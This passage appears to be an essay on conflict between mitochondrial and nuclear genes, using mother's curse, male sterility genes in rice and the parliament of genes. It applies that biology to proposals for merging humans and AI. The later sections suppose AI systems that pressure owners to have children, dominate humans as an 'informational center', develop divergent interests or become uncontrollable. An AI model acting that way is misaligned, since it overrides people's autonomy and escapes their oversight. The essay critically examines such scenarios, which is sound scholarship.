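Inbreeding weakens the curse, because a male with poor sperm who mates with his sister reduces the transmission of the mtDNA they share.

Suppose a fraction f of females mate with a brother and the rest mate at random. The mutation reduces male fertility by a fraction h, and each female has only one mate, so she can't make up the loss with another. While the mutation is rare, a female who carries it has on average 1 − fh times as many offspring as one who doesn't, ignoring any effect on her own body. If 4 per cent of females mate with a brother and the mutation halves male fertility, the mutant mtDNA loses 0.04 × 0.5, or 2 per cent, of its copies each generation.

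The table applies this to Frank and Hurst's mutation, which lowers female fitness by 1 per cent and arises once in 10,000 transmissions. The last column shows how much a strong-form mutation that also halves male fertility must benefit females in order to spread.

| Females that mate with a brother | Share of the population with the weak-form mutation | Benefit to females that the strong-form mutation needs |
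|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | any |
| 1% | 0.67% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 0.34% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.17% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 0.07% | 14% |

Even a little inbreeding therefore makes a large difference to mutations with small effects on females. In published models, modest levels are enough for selection on males to affect mtDNA. The effect depends on mates having the same mtDNA, whether or not they are close relatives. It is smaller where females mate with several males, because a fertile male can make up for a sterile one.

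By the same arithmetic, a mutation that harms females can spread. If 4 per cent of females mated with a brother, a mutation that raised male fertility by half and lowered female fertility by 1 per cent would spread, because the average gain of 2 per cent through brothers would exceed the loss.

Population structure also affects how much these mutations harm males. Edmands expects less harm in small or subdivided populations, where relatives mate more often, and more in species with very large populations, such as fruit flies. If she is right, the curse should be unusually strong in fruit flies, which provide most of the evidence, and results from them will overstate it for many vertebrates.

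### Sisters and paternal leakage

A male can also affect his sisters' offspring without mating with them. If brothers help their sisters find food or avoid predators, selection acts against a mutation that weakens the brothers. If brothers and sisters compete for food, selection could favour a mutation that harms the brothers, as Cosmides and Tooby suggested. Keaney and colleagues tested this in fruit flies in 2020, and Edmands summarises their work as showing that selection through relatives can strengthen or weaken the curse, depending on whether males and females compete or cooperate.

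Fathers sometimes pass on mtDNA as well. If a share m of transmitted mtDNA comes from fathers, a mutation that reduces male fertility by h spreads only if its benefit to females is greater than mh/(1 − m). Reported rates of paternal inheritance range from about one offspring in a million in mice to 6 per cent in some fruit flies and in the wild flower *Silene vulgaris*. For a mutation that halves male fertility, the required benefit is negligible in mice and about 3 per cent where the rate is 6 per cent. The 3 per cent figure is an overestimate, because an offspring that inherits some paternal mtDNA usually gets most of its mtDNA from the mother.

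Leakage therefore weakens the curse without removing it. There is evidence for the curse in fruit flies, mice, copepods and people, and there are reports of paternal transmission in all four. Beekman, Dowling and Aanen (2014) point out in *The costs of being male* that more leakage would also allow more mixing of mtDNA, which transmission through one parent prevents.

### Compensation by nuclear genes

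Inbreeding, leakage and selection through sisters all act on the mitochondrial mutation itself. Nuclear compensation instead leaves the mutation in place and repairs the damage it does to males, much as a restorer gene does in plants.

Selection for a nuclear gene that compensates for the mutation is stronger when the mutation is more common. Take a mutation that halves male fertility and a rare, dominant autosomal gene that fully restores it without harmful side effects. If 1 per cent of males have the mutation, the gene raises its male carriers' average fertility by about 0.5 per cent. Half of the gene's copies pass through males, so its overall advantage is about 0.25 per cent. If every male has the mutation, the gene doubles its male carriers' fertility and its overall advantage is 50 per cent. Compensation will therefore tend to evolve after a mutation has harmed many males.

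A compensating gene on the Y chromosome would spread twice as fast as one on a non-sex chromosome, because all its copies pass through males. The Y has few genes, which limits the supply of suitable mutations. But Discover's *Why sons inherit their mother's curse* notes that changes on the fly's Y alter the activity of genes throughout the genome, particularly those that control mitochondria. Compensation would spread more slowly on the X, because only a third of its copies pass through males. According to Moran, the X in both mammals and nematodes has unusually few genes for mitochondrial proteins. This fits the idea that selection has moved such genes to other chromosomes, though the X also differs from those chromosomes in other ways.

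*Mechanistic theories of aging* notes that nuclear variants that help males compensate for harmful mtDNA may be bad for females. On an autosome, such a variant can spread as long as it helps males more than it harms females. In theory, Y-linked mutations could also produce a "father's curse", in which changes that benefit males indirectly harm females.

Compensation would also explain why most of the evidence comes from animals that researchers can cross. As with suppressed sterility genes in plants, a male-harming mutation may cause visible harm only when a cross separates it from the nuclear genes of its home population. Wild males may therefore be harmed less than large effects in a fly panel suggest.

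There is a risk of using compensation to explain away every negative result. It can account for healthy males in an undisturbed population, but it doesn't easily explain why females still did worse in crosses where researchers separated mtDNA from its usual nuclear genes. Those results are evidence against mother's curse as a general rule, though it may still occur in particular populations.

Researchers still disagree about whether nuclear genes can compensate as fast as harmful mitochondrial mutations arise. Carnegie and colleagues expect compensation to lag because mitochondrial genes evolve faster than nuclear ones. Moran cites a model in which repeated rounds of mutation and compensation leave males with a sizeable burden that depends strongly on population size. Measuring that burden would require comparing the survival and fertility of wild males that carry different mtDNA alongside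 the nuclear genes they normally inherit. Very little such evidence exists outside the French Canadian genealogies.

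## How much of the conflict is gone and how much is only suppressed

Most flowering plants make working pollen, and most male animals are fertile. We can't infer from this how much their mitochondrial and nuclear genes still conflict, because harm can be absent for different reasons. The genes' interests may no longer be opposed. They may still be opposed, but with no mitochondrial gene that reduces male fertility. Or such a gene may exist, but a nuclear gene cancels its effect.

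### Why harm can be absent

Opposed interests disappear when a gene changes how it is inherited. A gene that moved from the mitochondria to the nucleus now passes through sperm and pollen as well as eggs, so it no longer gains from small increases in seed at the expense of pollen. The few lineages that have lost all their mtDNA have no mitonuclear conflict left, but Havird and colleagues note that they are parasites that take energy from other cells. Competition between mtDNA copies in one body can also stop temporarily. If all the copies in an egg are identical, selection has no differences to act on until the next mutation.

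The bacterium *Buchnera* probably has interests opposed to its host's but no means of acting on them. It lives inside aphids, supplies nutrients missing from their diet and passes to the next generation only through eggs, so a mutant that gave aphids more daughters and fewer sons could spread. Queller and Strassmann know of no such conflict (*Problems of multi-species organisms*, 2016). They point out that *Buchnera* has lost so much of its genome that few genes remain that could cause one. Selection on those genes is also weak, because few bacteria enter each egg.

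Restorer genes are the clearest example of a countermeasure. A rice plant with a restorer gene still has the sterility gene in its mitochondria, and selection on that gene still favors stopping pollen.

| Why there is no visible harm | Examples | What could bring harm back |
|---|---|---|
| The opposed interests are gone | genes that moved to the nucleus; parasites without mtDNA | a change in how the genes pass to offspring |
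| No gene acts on them | *Buchnera* in aphids; probably most animal mtDNA | a new mutation |
| A nuclear gene cancels the effect | restored rice and maize; many K snails around Lyon | loss of the nuclear gene, or a cross with a population that lacks it |

Some conflict is still in the open, as in wild plants with both females and hermaphrodites and in the male-sterile D snails.

### What *Wolbachia* does that mitochondria don't

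*Wolbachia*, which infects many insects, other arthropods and nematodes, is a useful comparison. It belongs to the same class of bacteria as the ancestor of mitochondria and also passes mainly through eggs, but it joined its hosts much more recently. Havird and colleagues compare the ways in which the two are known to alter their hosts' reproduction:

| Effect on the host | How it helps genes that pass through mothers | *Wolbachia* | Mitochondria |
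|---|---|---|---|
| Males die, or are weak or sterile | sisters or female organs may get more resources | yes | yes |
| Females reproduce without males | all the offspring are daughters | yes | no known case |
| Males develop as females | they can pass the genes on | yes | no known case |
| Sperm from carriers fail with non-carriers | competing females have fewer offspring | yes | no known case |

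A book louse, a small insect, may be an exception. Some of its females have only daughters and carry very unusual mtDNA, but nobody has shown that the mtDNA is the cause. The discovery of mitochondrial male sterility in *Physa acuta* added an animal to the known cases, but not a new kind of effect.

One explanation for the difference is that mitochondria no longer have suitable genes. The only proteins that mammalian mtDNA encodes are respiratory, so a mutation that changes one usually affects respiration. *Wolbachia* has more genes, and Queller and Strassmann add that its strains can exchange DNA and that it still has mobile DNA sequences, which older symbionts usually lose. In another young symbiont, *Spiroplasma*, a single gene can be enough. Havird and colleagues describe how the gene *Spaid* kills male flies by targeting the proteins that adjust the activity of their X chromosome.

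The other explanation is that mitochondria do affect reproduction in more ways, but nuclear genes suppress the effects, as restorer genes do in plants. Animal mtDNA could have genes like the ones restorers suppress, with effects that nobody has exposed.

The evidence favours the first explanation for fruit flies. Researchers have repeatedly combined fly mtDNA with nuclear genes from other populations, which should expose any hidden gene that turns sons into daughters, because broods without sons would be hard to miss. This evidence is weaker if the populations share the same suppressor, and few other animals have been tested as much. Similar conflicts may have been missed in those animals, since male sterility in the snail went unnoticed even though the species is common.

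Plants also support the first explanation. Their mtDNA rearranges often and produces new genes, and cytoplasmic male sterility is far more common in plants than in animals. Chloroplast genomes are more stable, and biologists have rarely linked them to such conflict. But male organs also depend less on chloroplasts, so the stability of chloroplast genomes may not be the reason. Havird and colleagues suggest looking at animals outside the bilaterians, the group that includes insects, snails and vertebrates. Some of these animals have unusually structured mtDNA. If a shortage of genetic raw material limits conflict, the animals with unusual mtDNA should have more conflict.

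"Lost capacity" may be a misleading name for this explanation, because nobody knows whether the ancestor of mitochondria could manipulate its host's reproduction. Today's sterility genes arose later, so the supply of new mutations matters more than what the ancestor could do.

### A hidden sterility gene in ordinary rice

*Japonica* rice, one of the two main types of Asian rice, makes normal pollen even though its mtDNA contains *orf288*, the reading frame that supplied most of the sterility gene in wild-abortive rice. According to *Cryptic cytoplasmic male sterility-causing gene in the mitochondrial genome* (2024), researchers used repeated crossing to replace the nuclear genes of *japonica* plants with those of African rice, a separate species. The resulting plants had stunted anthers and set no seed. Their anthers contained *orf288* RNA, while those of plants with restored fertility did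 not.

In *A mitochondrial gene orf288 is a cytoplasmic male sterility-causing gene*, Toriyama, Iwai and colleagues (2024) tested whether the sterility came from *orf288* or from a general mismatch between the two species' genomes. African rice is hard to modify genetically, so they deleted *orf288* from the mtDNA of a *japonica* variety, Taichung 65, and then crossed those plants with African rice over several generations. The offspring were fertile even when they had no *japonica* chromosome segments left, so African nuclear genes can work with *japonica* mitochondria as long as *orf288* is absent.

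African rice has no *orf288* in its own mtDNA, so it doesn't need to suppress the gene. *Japonica* rice has the gene and does need to suppress it. The restoring effect came from a region of chromosome 10 with several genes for RNA-binding PPR proteins. Three of these were good candidates for the restorer, and all three are defective in African rice. One is *rf4*, the *japonica* version of the gene for the restorer RF4. Geneticists had called *rf4* non-functional because it doesn't restore pollen in wild-abortive rice.

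Toriyama, Iwai and colleagues (2026), in *Non-functional allele of RESTORER OF FERTILITY 4 is functional*, disabled the three genes in Taichung 65. Growing plants from modified cells often causes unrelated mutations that reduce fertility, so they first disabled the genes in plants without *orf288* and checked that these plants set seed well. They then used pollen from these plants to fertilize ordinary Taichung 65, whose mitochondria still had *orf288*, and bred from the offspring.

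| Disabled nuclear genes | *orf288* RNA in the anthers |
|---|---|
| none | not detected |
| *PPR461* | not detected |
| *PPR794* | not detected |
| *rf4* | present |
| *rf4* and *PPR794* | present |
| all three | present |

The supposedly non-functional *rf4* therefore does reduce *orf288* RNA. But the plants without it still had less of this RNA than the sterile line with African nuclear genes, and they remained fertile. In the knockout lines, 79 to 94 per cent of flowers set seed, and the figure was 91 per cent in the line lacking all three genes.

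Toriyama and colleagues suspect that at least one more nuclear gene helps suppress *orf288*. It could encode another RNA-binding protein, a partner of RF4 or an enzyme that limits the damage. If they are right, *japonica* rice has overlapping countermeasures, and losing one of them has no visible effect on the plant.

How *rf4* works is also unclear. Its protein is 95 per cent identical to the version that restores wild-abortive rice, but 5 of the 18 repeats differ in the amino acids that determine which RNA base they bind. The PPR code predicts where the restoring version binds the wild-abortive RNA, but it predicts no convincing site for the *japonica* version in the coding part of *orf288*.

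These experiments show that *japonica* rice suppresses a gene that can cause sterility, but not that the gene ever spread at the expense of nuclear genes. To spread this way, male-sterile plants with *orf288* would have to leave more surviving seeds than fertile plants. This is unlikely in a modern rice field, where plants mostly fertilise themselves and a plant without pollen may set little seed. It is more plausible in wild ancestors that crossed more often. The suppression may also have evolved for other reasons, such as removing faulty RNA in general.

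### What crosses can reveal

The deletion experiment helps distinguish a hidden sterility gene from ordinary incompatibility. Rice can do without *orf288*, and removing it solves the problem. In the fruit fly mismatch between a mitochondrial transfer RNA and its enzyme, the fly needs both parts, so deleting either would do more harm.

The sex that is harmed offers another clue, because a gene that spread by stopping pollen should harm male function and leave seed production intact, whereas incompatibility can harm either sex or both. This clue isn't decisive, since sperm and pollen may just be more sensitive to poor respiration. The best evidence comes from measuring transmission. If plants with the suspect mtDNA leave more seeds than other plants when no restorer is present, the sterility helps that mtDNA spread.

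A single cross between two populations may not reveal the conflict. Suppose one population has a dominant restorer and the other doesn't. Every first-generation hybrid inherits a copy of the restorer from its mother, so all the hybrids may be fertile. If researchers keep crossing the descendants with the population that lacks the restorer, the share of plants carrying it halves each time. After four more crosses, only 1 plant in 16 still has it, and the sterility is easy to see.

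Crosses also can't expose a sterility gene if both populations have suppressors for it, or detect a past conflict if the sterility gene has since disappeared. Healthy offspring from a cross are therefore weak evidence that two genomes have never been in conflict.

### Many conflicts under one rule

Mitochondrial and nuclear genes have had a series of separate conflicts since endosymbiosis, rather than a single continuous one. No known sterility gene is nearly that old. The rule that mitochondria pass only through mothers has lasted, though with many exceptions. Under this rule, a conflict begins when a suitable mutation arises. It ends when the mutation disappears, when a restorer spreads to every plant, or when the species changes how it reproduces. A new mutation can then start another conflict.

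Havird and colleagues think that opposed selection was probably stronger soon after the merger, when mitochondria had larger genomes and more independence. The first conflicts were more likely to be over replication than male fertility, since conflict over male fertility requires males or male organs. Researchers disagree about how the host responded. One proposal is that sex evolved partly because reshuffled nuclear genes could adjust to mitochondrial mutations. In a different model, selfish symbionts spread more easily with sex, which suggests that the host must have controlled them before sex evolved. Direct evidence from that period is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

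### The parliament of genes

Most organisms work well despite these conflicts, and the biologist Egbert Leigh offered an explanation in 1971. A gene that spreads by harming the organism reduces the transmission of most other genes. Selection therefore favours mutations that suppress it, and these can arise in any of the far more numerous other genes, a majority that Leigh compared to a parliament.

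*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) uses models to address Cosmides and Tooby's objection that the right suppressor may not arise in time. In these models, a gene increases its own transmission by changing a trait of the organism. A suppressor of that gene spreads if it reduces the organism's fitness less than the distorted trait does.

In one version of the model, a distorting gene of strength k reduces the organism's fitness by k/2, and a suppressor reduces it by 10 per cent. The suppressor spreads when k = 0.6, because the gene reduces fitness by 30 per cent, but not when k = 0.1, because the gene reduces it by only 5 per cent. The lasting loss of fitness is therefore at most about 10 per cent, the loss caused by the suppressor itself.

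Selection on the distorting gene makes suppression more likely. A stronger version of the gene replaces a weaker one as long as it gains more in transmission than it loses by harming the organism. With these numbers, selection favours stronger versions well past k = 0.2, the point at which a suppressor can spread.

Scott and West then allowed for the wait before a suppressor appears. Let θ be the share of the genome that gains from the distortion, and let D and S be the rates at which each gene produces new distorters and new suppressors. When suppressors spread quickly once they appear, the fraction of time with an unsuppressed distorter is about

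θD/((1 − θ)S).

The size of the genome cancels out, because a larger genome produces proportionally more distorters and suppressors. Scott and West estimate that in human females, the genes that would gain from extra daughters, on the X chromosomes and in the cytoplasm, make up about 4 per cent of the genome. If D and S are equal, an unsuppressed distorter would be present about 4 per cent of the time. If suppressors arise at a tenth of that rate, one would be present about 42 per cent of the time. So Cosmides and Tooby's objection still matters where suppressors are hard to produce. Flowering plants are probably not such a case, because they have hundreds of PPR genes that mutation can redirect.

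Evidence from fruit flies supports the model. Researchers have found suppressors on other chromosomes in most species with an X-linked gene that distorts the sex ratio. Populations of *Drosophila simulans* with stronger distorters also tend to have stronger suppression, and crosses between species have revealed distorters whose effects were hidden in both species. A suppressor of another sex-ratio distorter went from rare to universal in about five generations.

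Mitochondria are a less direct test of Scott and West's model, because their detailed examples were an X-linked gene, a gene active only when it comes from the mother, and a gene on mobile bacterial DNA. Still, the general model fits *japonica* rice. It predicts that a distorter eventually disappears if its suppressor is active only when it meets the distorter, but can remain in the population without doing harm if the suppressor is always active. The second case seems to apply to *orf288*.

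Species with both females and hermaphrodites fit the model less well, because it predicts that a population will seldom keep much variation in both the distorter and its suppressor. The model assumes one large population and that suppression barely reduces a plant's fitness, whereas wild plants live in scattered patches and some restorers reduce pollen quality. Scott and West claim only that suppression is the most common outcome.

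Even where the majority of genes suppresses a selfish one, as Leigh described, their opposed interests remain. A suppressor changes a mitochondrial gene's effect but not how the gene is inherited, so selection can still favour a new version that escapes suppression.

### Whether a divided organism is still one organism

Biologists differ over how much conflict something can contain and still count as a single organism. David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed in *Beyond society* (2009) that the defining trait of an organism is almost complete cooperation among its parts. By this standard, the parts needn't belong to the same species or even touch each other.

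Queller and Strassmann don't count a malaria parasite and its host as one organism, although their body chemistry interacts in many ways, because each has adaptations that work against the other. They do count a cell and its mitochondria as one, even though they discuss the conflict over male sterility in plants. They also count *Buchnera* as part of its aphid, but they exclude *Wolbachia* because it harms its hosts in too many ways. These judgements are reasonable, but the definition sets no numerical limit on conflict, so borderline cases depend on what a biologist regards as "very little".

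*Contextual organismality* describes a stricter test from Gardner and Grafen (2009), under which selection between groups must have eliminated selection within them. Many animals would fail this test if it were taken literally, because copies of mtDNA still compete inside their bodies, so it works better as an ideal that real organisms approach. The same paper mentions another test for partnerships between species, which requires the partners to depend on each other and pass together from parent to offspring. Mitochondria in a flowering plant come close to meeting it, since they and the plant's nuclear genes depend on each other and pass together through the mother. The two still conflict over pollen, and sterility genes still spread.

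*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* treats individuality as a matter of degree that depends on how far the parts' interests coincide. They coincide completely in a small group of genetically identical cells. In a plant, the interests of mitochondrial and nuclear genes coincide in seeds, which carry both, but not in pollen, which usually passes on only nuclear genes. An evolutionary individual is a unit that reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole. A plant is therefore an individual in this sense when it makes seeds, but only partly one when it makes pollen.

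The philosopher Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that describing an organism as an agent requires its traits to serve a single goal, and that conflict among its genes can undermine this unity. Most traits meet the requirement well enough. For example, roots that find water and leaves that catch light help both the mitochondrial and nuclear genes of a plant. The exception is how the plant divides resources between seeds and pollen, because no single division is best for both sets of genes.

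Residual conflict therefore doesn't stop a plant from counting as one organism, but it limits which traits we can explain by their benefit to the whole plant. Whether a plant counts as one organism can also depend on its population. Queller and Strassmann judge organisms by actual rather than potential conflict, so *japonica* rice easily counts as one while its nuclear genes keep *orf288* silent. The same mitochondria stop a plant with African nuclear genes from making working pollen.

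## Claims that merged humans and AI systems would share interests

Some people in the AI industry recommend merging humans with AI so that humans don't end up in conflict with it or fall behind it. Some evolutionary biologists have asked what it would take for a human and an AI system to become one individual. Even then, their interests might differ in some ways, as those of a plant and its mitochondria do.

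### AI copied from parent to child

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, set out the idea in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). He distinguishes two ways separate living things have become parts of a larger individual. In a fraternal transition, relatives join, as when single cells evolved into many-celled organisms. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners join, as when the ancestor of mitochondria entered its host. Rainey thinks people are very unlikely to join into anything like a bee colony, but he calls a merger between humans and AI devices "imminently realizable".

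Natural selection can act on human–AI pairs only if the pairs differ, reproduce and have offspring that resemble them. Humans already meet these conditions, but AI devices don't reproduce. Rainey suggests that a law could make up for this by requiring everyone to have an AI device and to pass its contents to a new device for each child. The child would then inherit algorithms shaped by years of a parent's use. Parents already do something similar when they hand down a phone with its apps and subscriptions.

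Suppose two versions of such an AI are equally common, and each child gets a copy of its mother's. Women with version A average 2.1 children, and women with version B average 2.0. After ten generations, about 62 per cent of people will have version A, even if nobody chose it over B. Selection would favour AI that helps its owner have children, and Rainey expects this to align the partners' "replicative fates". The AI would depend on people from the start, and he predicts people would come to depend on it too.

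Rainey accepts that people and hammers have shaped each other, but he thinks people and AI could adapt to each other much faster because AI can learn from a person and respond immediately.

He also asks whether children should inherit the AI from one parent or both. Citing mitochondria, he expects inheritance from one parent to work best, because inheritance from both could create conflicts that harm the child. In mitochondria, however, inheritance from one parent also creates the conflict over males.

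### Red and green bacteria

Rainey uses the term "ecological scaffolding" for outside conditions that make groups reproduce as units. His proposed law is one example. Another is an experiment with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The strains differed only in their fluorescent protein, which was red in one and green in the other, but the green strain grew faster.

The researchers put equal amounts of both strains in each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, used each to start two new ones, and discarded the rest. When they chose wells at random, green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to yellow, the colour of an equal mixture, both strains survived because selection between communities outweighed the green strain's advantage within them.

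The mixture lasted because the researchers kept choosing yellow wells, so the experiment doesn't show that the two strains came to share interests. Rainey relies on mathematical models for that claim. In the models, the strains evolve to affect each other's growth in ways that correct an uneven mixture, and the correction continues after the outside selection stops. He expects something similar in humans and AI, which would make the law less necessary over time.

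### Three routes to a combined individual

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey considers transitions in which a lineage produces the new part itself, as humans produce AI. He describes three routes by which humans and AI might form a combined individual:

| Route | What reproduces | What is inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI infrastructure | humans only | children inherit human genes; the AI keeps changes from its own retraining |
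| Replicating AI lineages | humans and AI systems, each in their own lineage | each lineage passes on its own traits, and the partnership may come to be inherited too |
| AI handed from parents to children | the human–AI pair | children inherit human genes and AI shaped by their parents' use |

Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit the first route. Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, so changes build up without any offspring. Such systems can affect which people do well, but the human–AI pair doesn't reproduce, so he places this route mostly outside full evolutionary individuality. It would come closer if institutions allowed people to have children only when paired with a particular AI system.

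The second route most resembles the origin of the eukaryotic cell, because two separate lineages become partners. If cooperation helped both to reproduce, selection could bring their interests closer together. But Rainey warns that independent AI lineages "may evolve divergent interests". The partnership would then need policing, such as penalties for cheating or the freedom to switch partners.

He considers the third route the clearest candidate for a new individual. The AI doesn't need to be in human eggs or sperm, as long as a stable rule ensures that children receive it.

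Businesses could provide another setting. They compete, but they don't usually produce new companies that resemble them. If a company kept its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system, someone could copy it to a new site and hire new staff. Competition would then favour the companies that were best at producing similar companies. Rainey expects these companies to select and keep staff who comply with the AI's routines.

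These claims are all speculative. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says the paper doesn't predict a transition and only clarifies how biologists could recognise one.

### Who would be in charge

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, imagine an AI system that doesn't replicate but is present throughout society. In the extreme case, they write, it could become an "informational center" that coordinates people's behaviour, memory and decisions. Humans would supply the reproduction, energy and bodies.

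In that arrangement, humans would be more like the mitochondria than the nucleus. Rainey made this comparison himself in 2026, arguing that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees control to the lineage that starts a merger. Humans could therefore end up in "an essential but subordinate role", even though they built the AI.

Shared reproductive success doesn't guarantee human autonomy. In the example with two versions of AI, version A would spread just as quickly if it raised the number of births by pressuring women to have children they didn't want. This pressure would help both the AI and its owner's genes spread, but would leave the owner with less control over her life.

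Rainey also worries that a government or a political or religious group could steer people towards its own goals by altering the algorithms that families pass on.

Michael Hochberg, Rainey's co-author, is less troubled by the loss of autonomy. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he says the transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier transitions also reduced autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of life. But a more stable form of life isn't necessarily better for its parts. According to the same release, AI evolving by natural selection could become uncontrollable. Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer the process towards cooperation while preserving human agency, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*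 (2025).

### Altman on the merge

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called merging with AI "probably our best-case scenario" in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can. He would prefer "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

Altman used "merge" loosely, to cover both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones, social media feeds and search engines influenced what people did, felt and thought. But he also wrote that he had become addicted to the internet and found its algorithms very hard to resist. So by his own account, close involvement with these systems didn't make them serve his interests. He hoped people would work out what a "successful merge" looks like, but he didn't describe one.

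He was still using the term in 2025, when he wrote in a post that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). He is also a co-founder of Merge Labs in a personal capacity. The company is developing ways to connect brains to computers. OpenAI invested in it in January 2026, in a funding round of about $250 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) justifies the investment by saying that such interfaces would help people express what they intend and give them more ability and agency, but it does not claim that they would align AI with human interests.

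The Nation (2026) wrote in July that, until very recently, Altman had made clear he didn't expect humanity to last long in its current form. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards before each increase. He may still favour merging, but the proposal relies on these measures instead.

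### Musk and other advocates

Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. At its public launch in 2019, he argued that even benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough brain interface would let them keep up by merging with it. Vance reports in *The Merge*, a magazine article about Neuralink's first patient, that Musk still expects humans and machines to become one. Musk's 2019 argument was mainly about speed, and in it he didn't explain why an AI system would come to share people's interests, though a faster connection could help them understand and direct it.

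Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that people will probably need to fuse with machines to keep control of the world. Naomi Bashkansky, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 to work on turning brain signals into text, is more optimistic. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), she predicts that AI systems will feel like "a natural, joyful extension of you". She imagines making coffee in 2027 while a device passes her thoughts to an AI agent. When she briefly thinks about the next day's lunch with a job candidate, the agent starts updating a chart for the lunch without being asked. This could be convenient, but it doesn't show that the agent and its user want the same things.

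### Dependence, partial alignment and identity

The weakest claim in these proposals is of dependence, meaning that one or both partners can't function well without the other. Rainey and Hochberg expect people to depend more on AI for memory, decisions and coordination. But someone can depend completely on a partner with different interests. *Cognition spaces* (2026) argues that a major evolutionary transition also needs ways to align incentives and suppress conflict, and that without them humans could become harmfully dependent on AI or lose their autonomy.

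Partial alignment means that many outcomes that benefit one partner also benefit the other. Rainey's 2023 proposal fits this description because it predicts that selection on human–AI pairs would increasingly align their reproduction. A related proposal, *AI as Part of Self* (2026), describes humans and AI as a "coupled epistemic unit", meaning they reason together and constrain each other, but the humans still make their own judgements based on their expertise and experience.

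If two partners had identical interests, no outcome could benefit one at the other's expense. None of these biologists or advocates claims that merging would produce identical interests. Altman comes closest with his "one team", but he presents it as something people should want, and members of a team can care about each other and still disagree about what to do. Even a combined evolutionary individual might not have a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a single mind would require.

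### The argument step by step

To get from integration to fully shared interests, we have to combine the biologists' reasoning with the advocates' hopes. The argument would go something like this:

1. Humans and AI systems can become so closely integrated that neither can function without the other.
2. Partners this closely integrated succeed or fail together, so neither can spread at the other's expense.
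3. When partners succeed or fail together, selection favours changes that help the pair and removes changes that help only one of them at the other's expense.
4. The partners therefore come to have the same evolutionary interests.
5. An AI system with the same evolutionary interests as humans would also protect what people care about.
6. Therefore, closely integrated humans and AI systems would have fully shared interests.

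Rainey's work supports parts of the first three steps, but his warning about subordinate humans counts against the fifth. Altman's argument is shorter. He assumes that humans and AI would conflict because they would be separate species competing for the same position, and he hopes that the conflict would end if they became one team.

### The best case for it

The best defence of the second step is to define integration as more than dependence, so that both partners must also pass to the next generation by the same route, as mitochondrial and nuclear genes do in clonal plants. People could choose how AI passes to children. For example, each child could receive a copy of one parent's AI, chosen by coin toss. Two inherited versions would then never compete in the same device. An owner's sons would also be as likely as daughters to pass the AI on, which would remove the main cause of mitonuclear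 conflict.

To support the third step, a defender can cite the bacteria, where selection between communities preserved a partnership that selection within them would have destroyed. Mitochondria are further evidence, because selection on both genomes removes most mutations that damage respiration. AI developers might do even better, because they can look for harmful behaviour and retrain the system as soon as they find it, whereas a plant's pollen is restored only after the right mutation arises.

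The fifth step is harder to defend, because people care about much more than having descendants. One reply is that the AI in Rainey's proposal would also learn directly from its owner. Years of corrections and requests could teach it what that person values, including things that don't affect how many children they have. The argument would then depend on good training as well as a shared reproductive fate.

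A defender could also argue that the interests need not be identical. If humans and AI were as well aligned as the mitochondrial and nuclear genes of most plants and animals, they would be much less likely to end up in the struggle between two species that Altman feared, though some of their interests could still conflict.

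## Whether the mitochondrial case carries over to human-AI systems

Partners that can't function without each other don't always succeed or fail together, though the case for merging humans with AI relies on the idea that they do. Plants and their mitochondria can't live apart, yet mitochondrial genes that stop pollen production have spread at the expense of nuclear genes. This kind of conflict has arisen separately in many plants and at least one snail.

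But we can't predict from mitochondria whether a particular human and AI system will come into conflict. Dependence between two genomes can coexist with conflict but doesn't cause it. Conflict arises only if the genomes are inherited by different routes and a mutation helps one at the other's expense.

We also can't use mitochondria to predict how bad a conflict between humans and AI would be. Most plants and animals suffer little visible harm from mitonuclear conflict, but this is partly because mitochondria have lost most of their genes. Havird and colleagues think the nucleus's takeover of mitochondrial functions, which biologists sometimes call "domestication", removed many sources of conflict. AI systems, by contrast, are gaining abilities, so the mildness of most mitonuclear conflict is a poor reason to expect mild conflict with AI.

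### Testing the argument

People and AI systems would probably not depend on each other the way mitochondria and cells do, and the argument starts from that mutual dependence. A mitochondrion depends on the particular cell that contains it, whereas a chatbot needs users but no particular one. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If the chatbot had harmed one of them and that person had left, the loss would have had almost no effect on whether OpenAI kept that version.

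Giving each child a copy of one parent's AI would help align the interests of human and AI only if the AI changed mainly as it passed from parent to child. Today, developers change AI systems through updates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to a single model, GPT-4o, in about a year. At that rate, a family's AI would go through about 125 updates in a 25-year generation. With each update, the developer could select for something other than the family's success. A family could refuse the updates, but its AI would soon be out of date.

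The argument is right that selection on human–AI pairs would favour changes that help the pair. But this matters only to the extent that the pairs' success determines which AI versions last. If a developer's choices matter more, a version can spread without helping its users.

The argument also assumes that an AI system that shares its owner's evolutionary interests would protect what the owner cares about. This would be doubtful even if every earlier step were sound, as the example of AI that pressures women into having more children shows.

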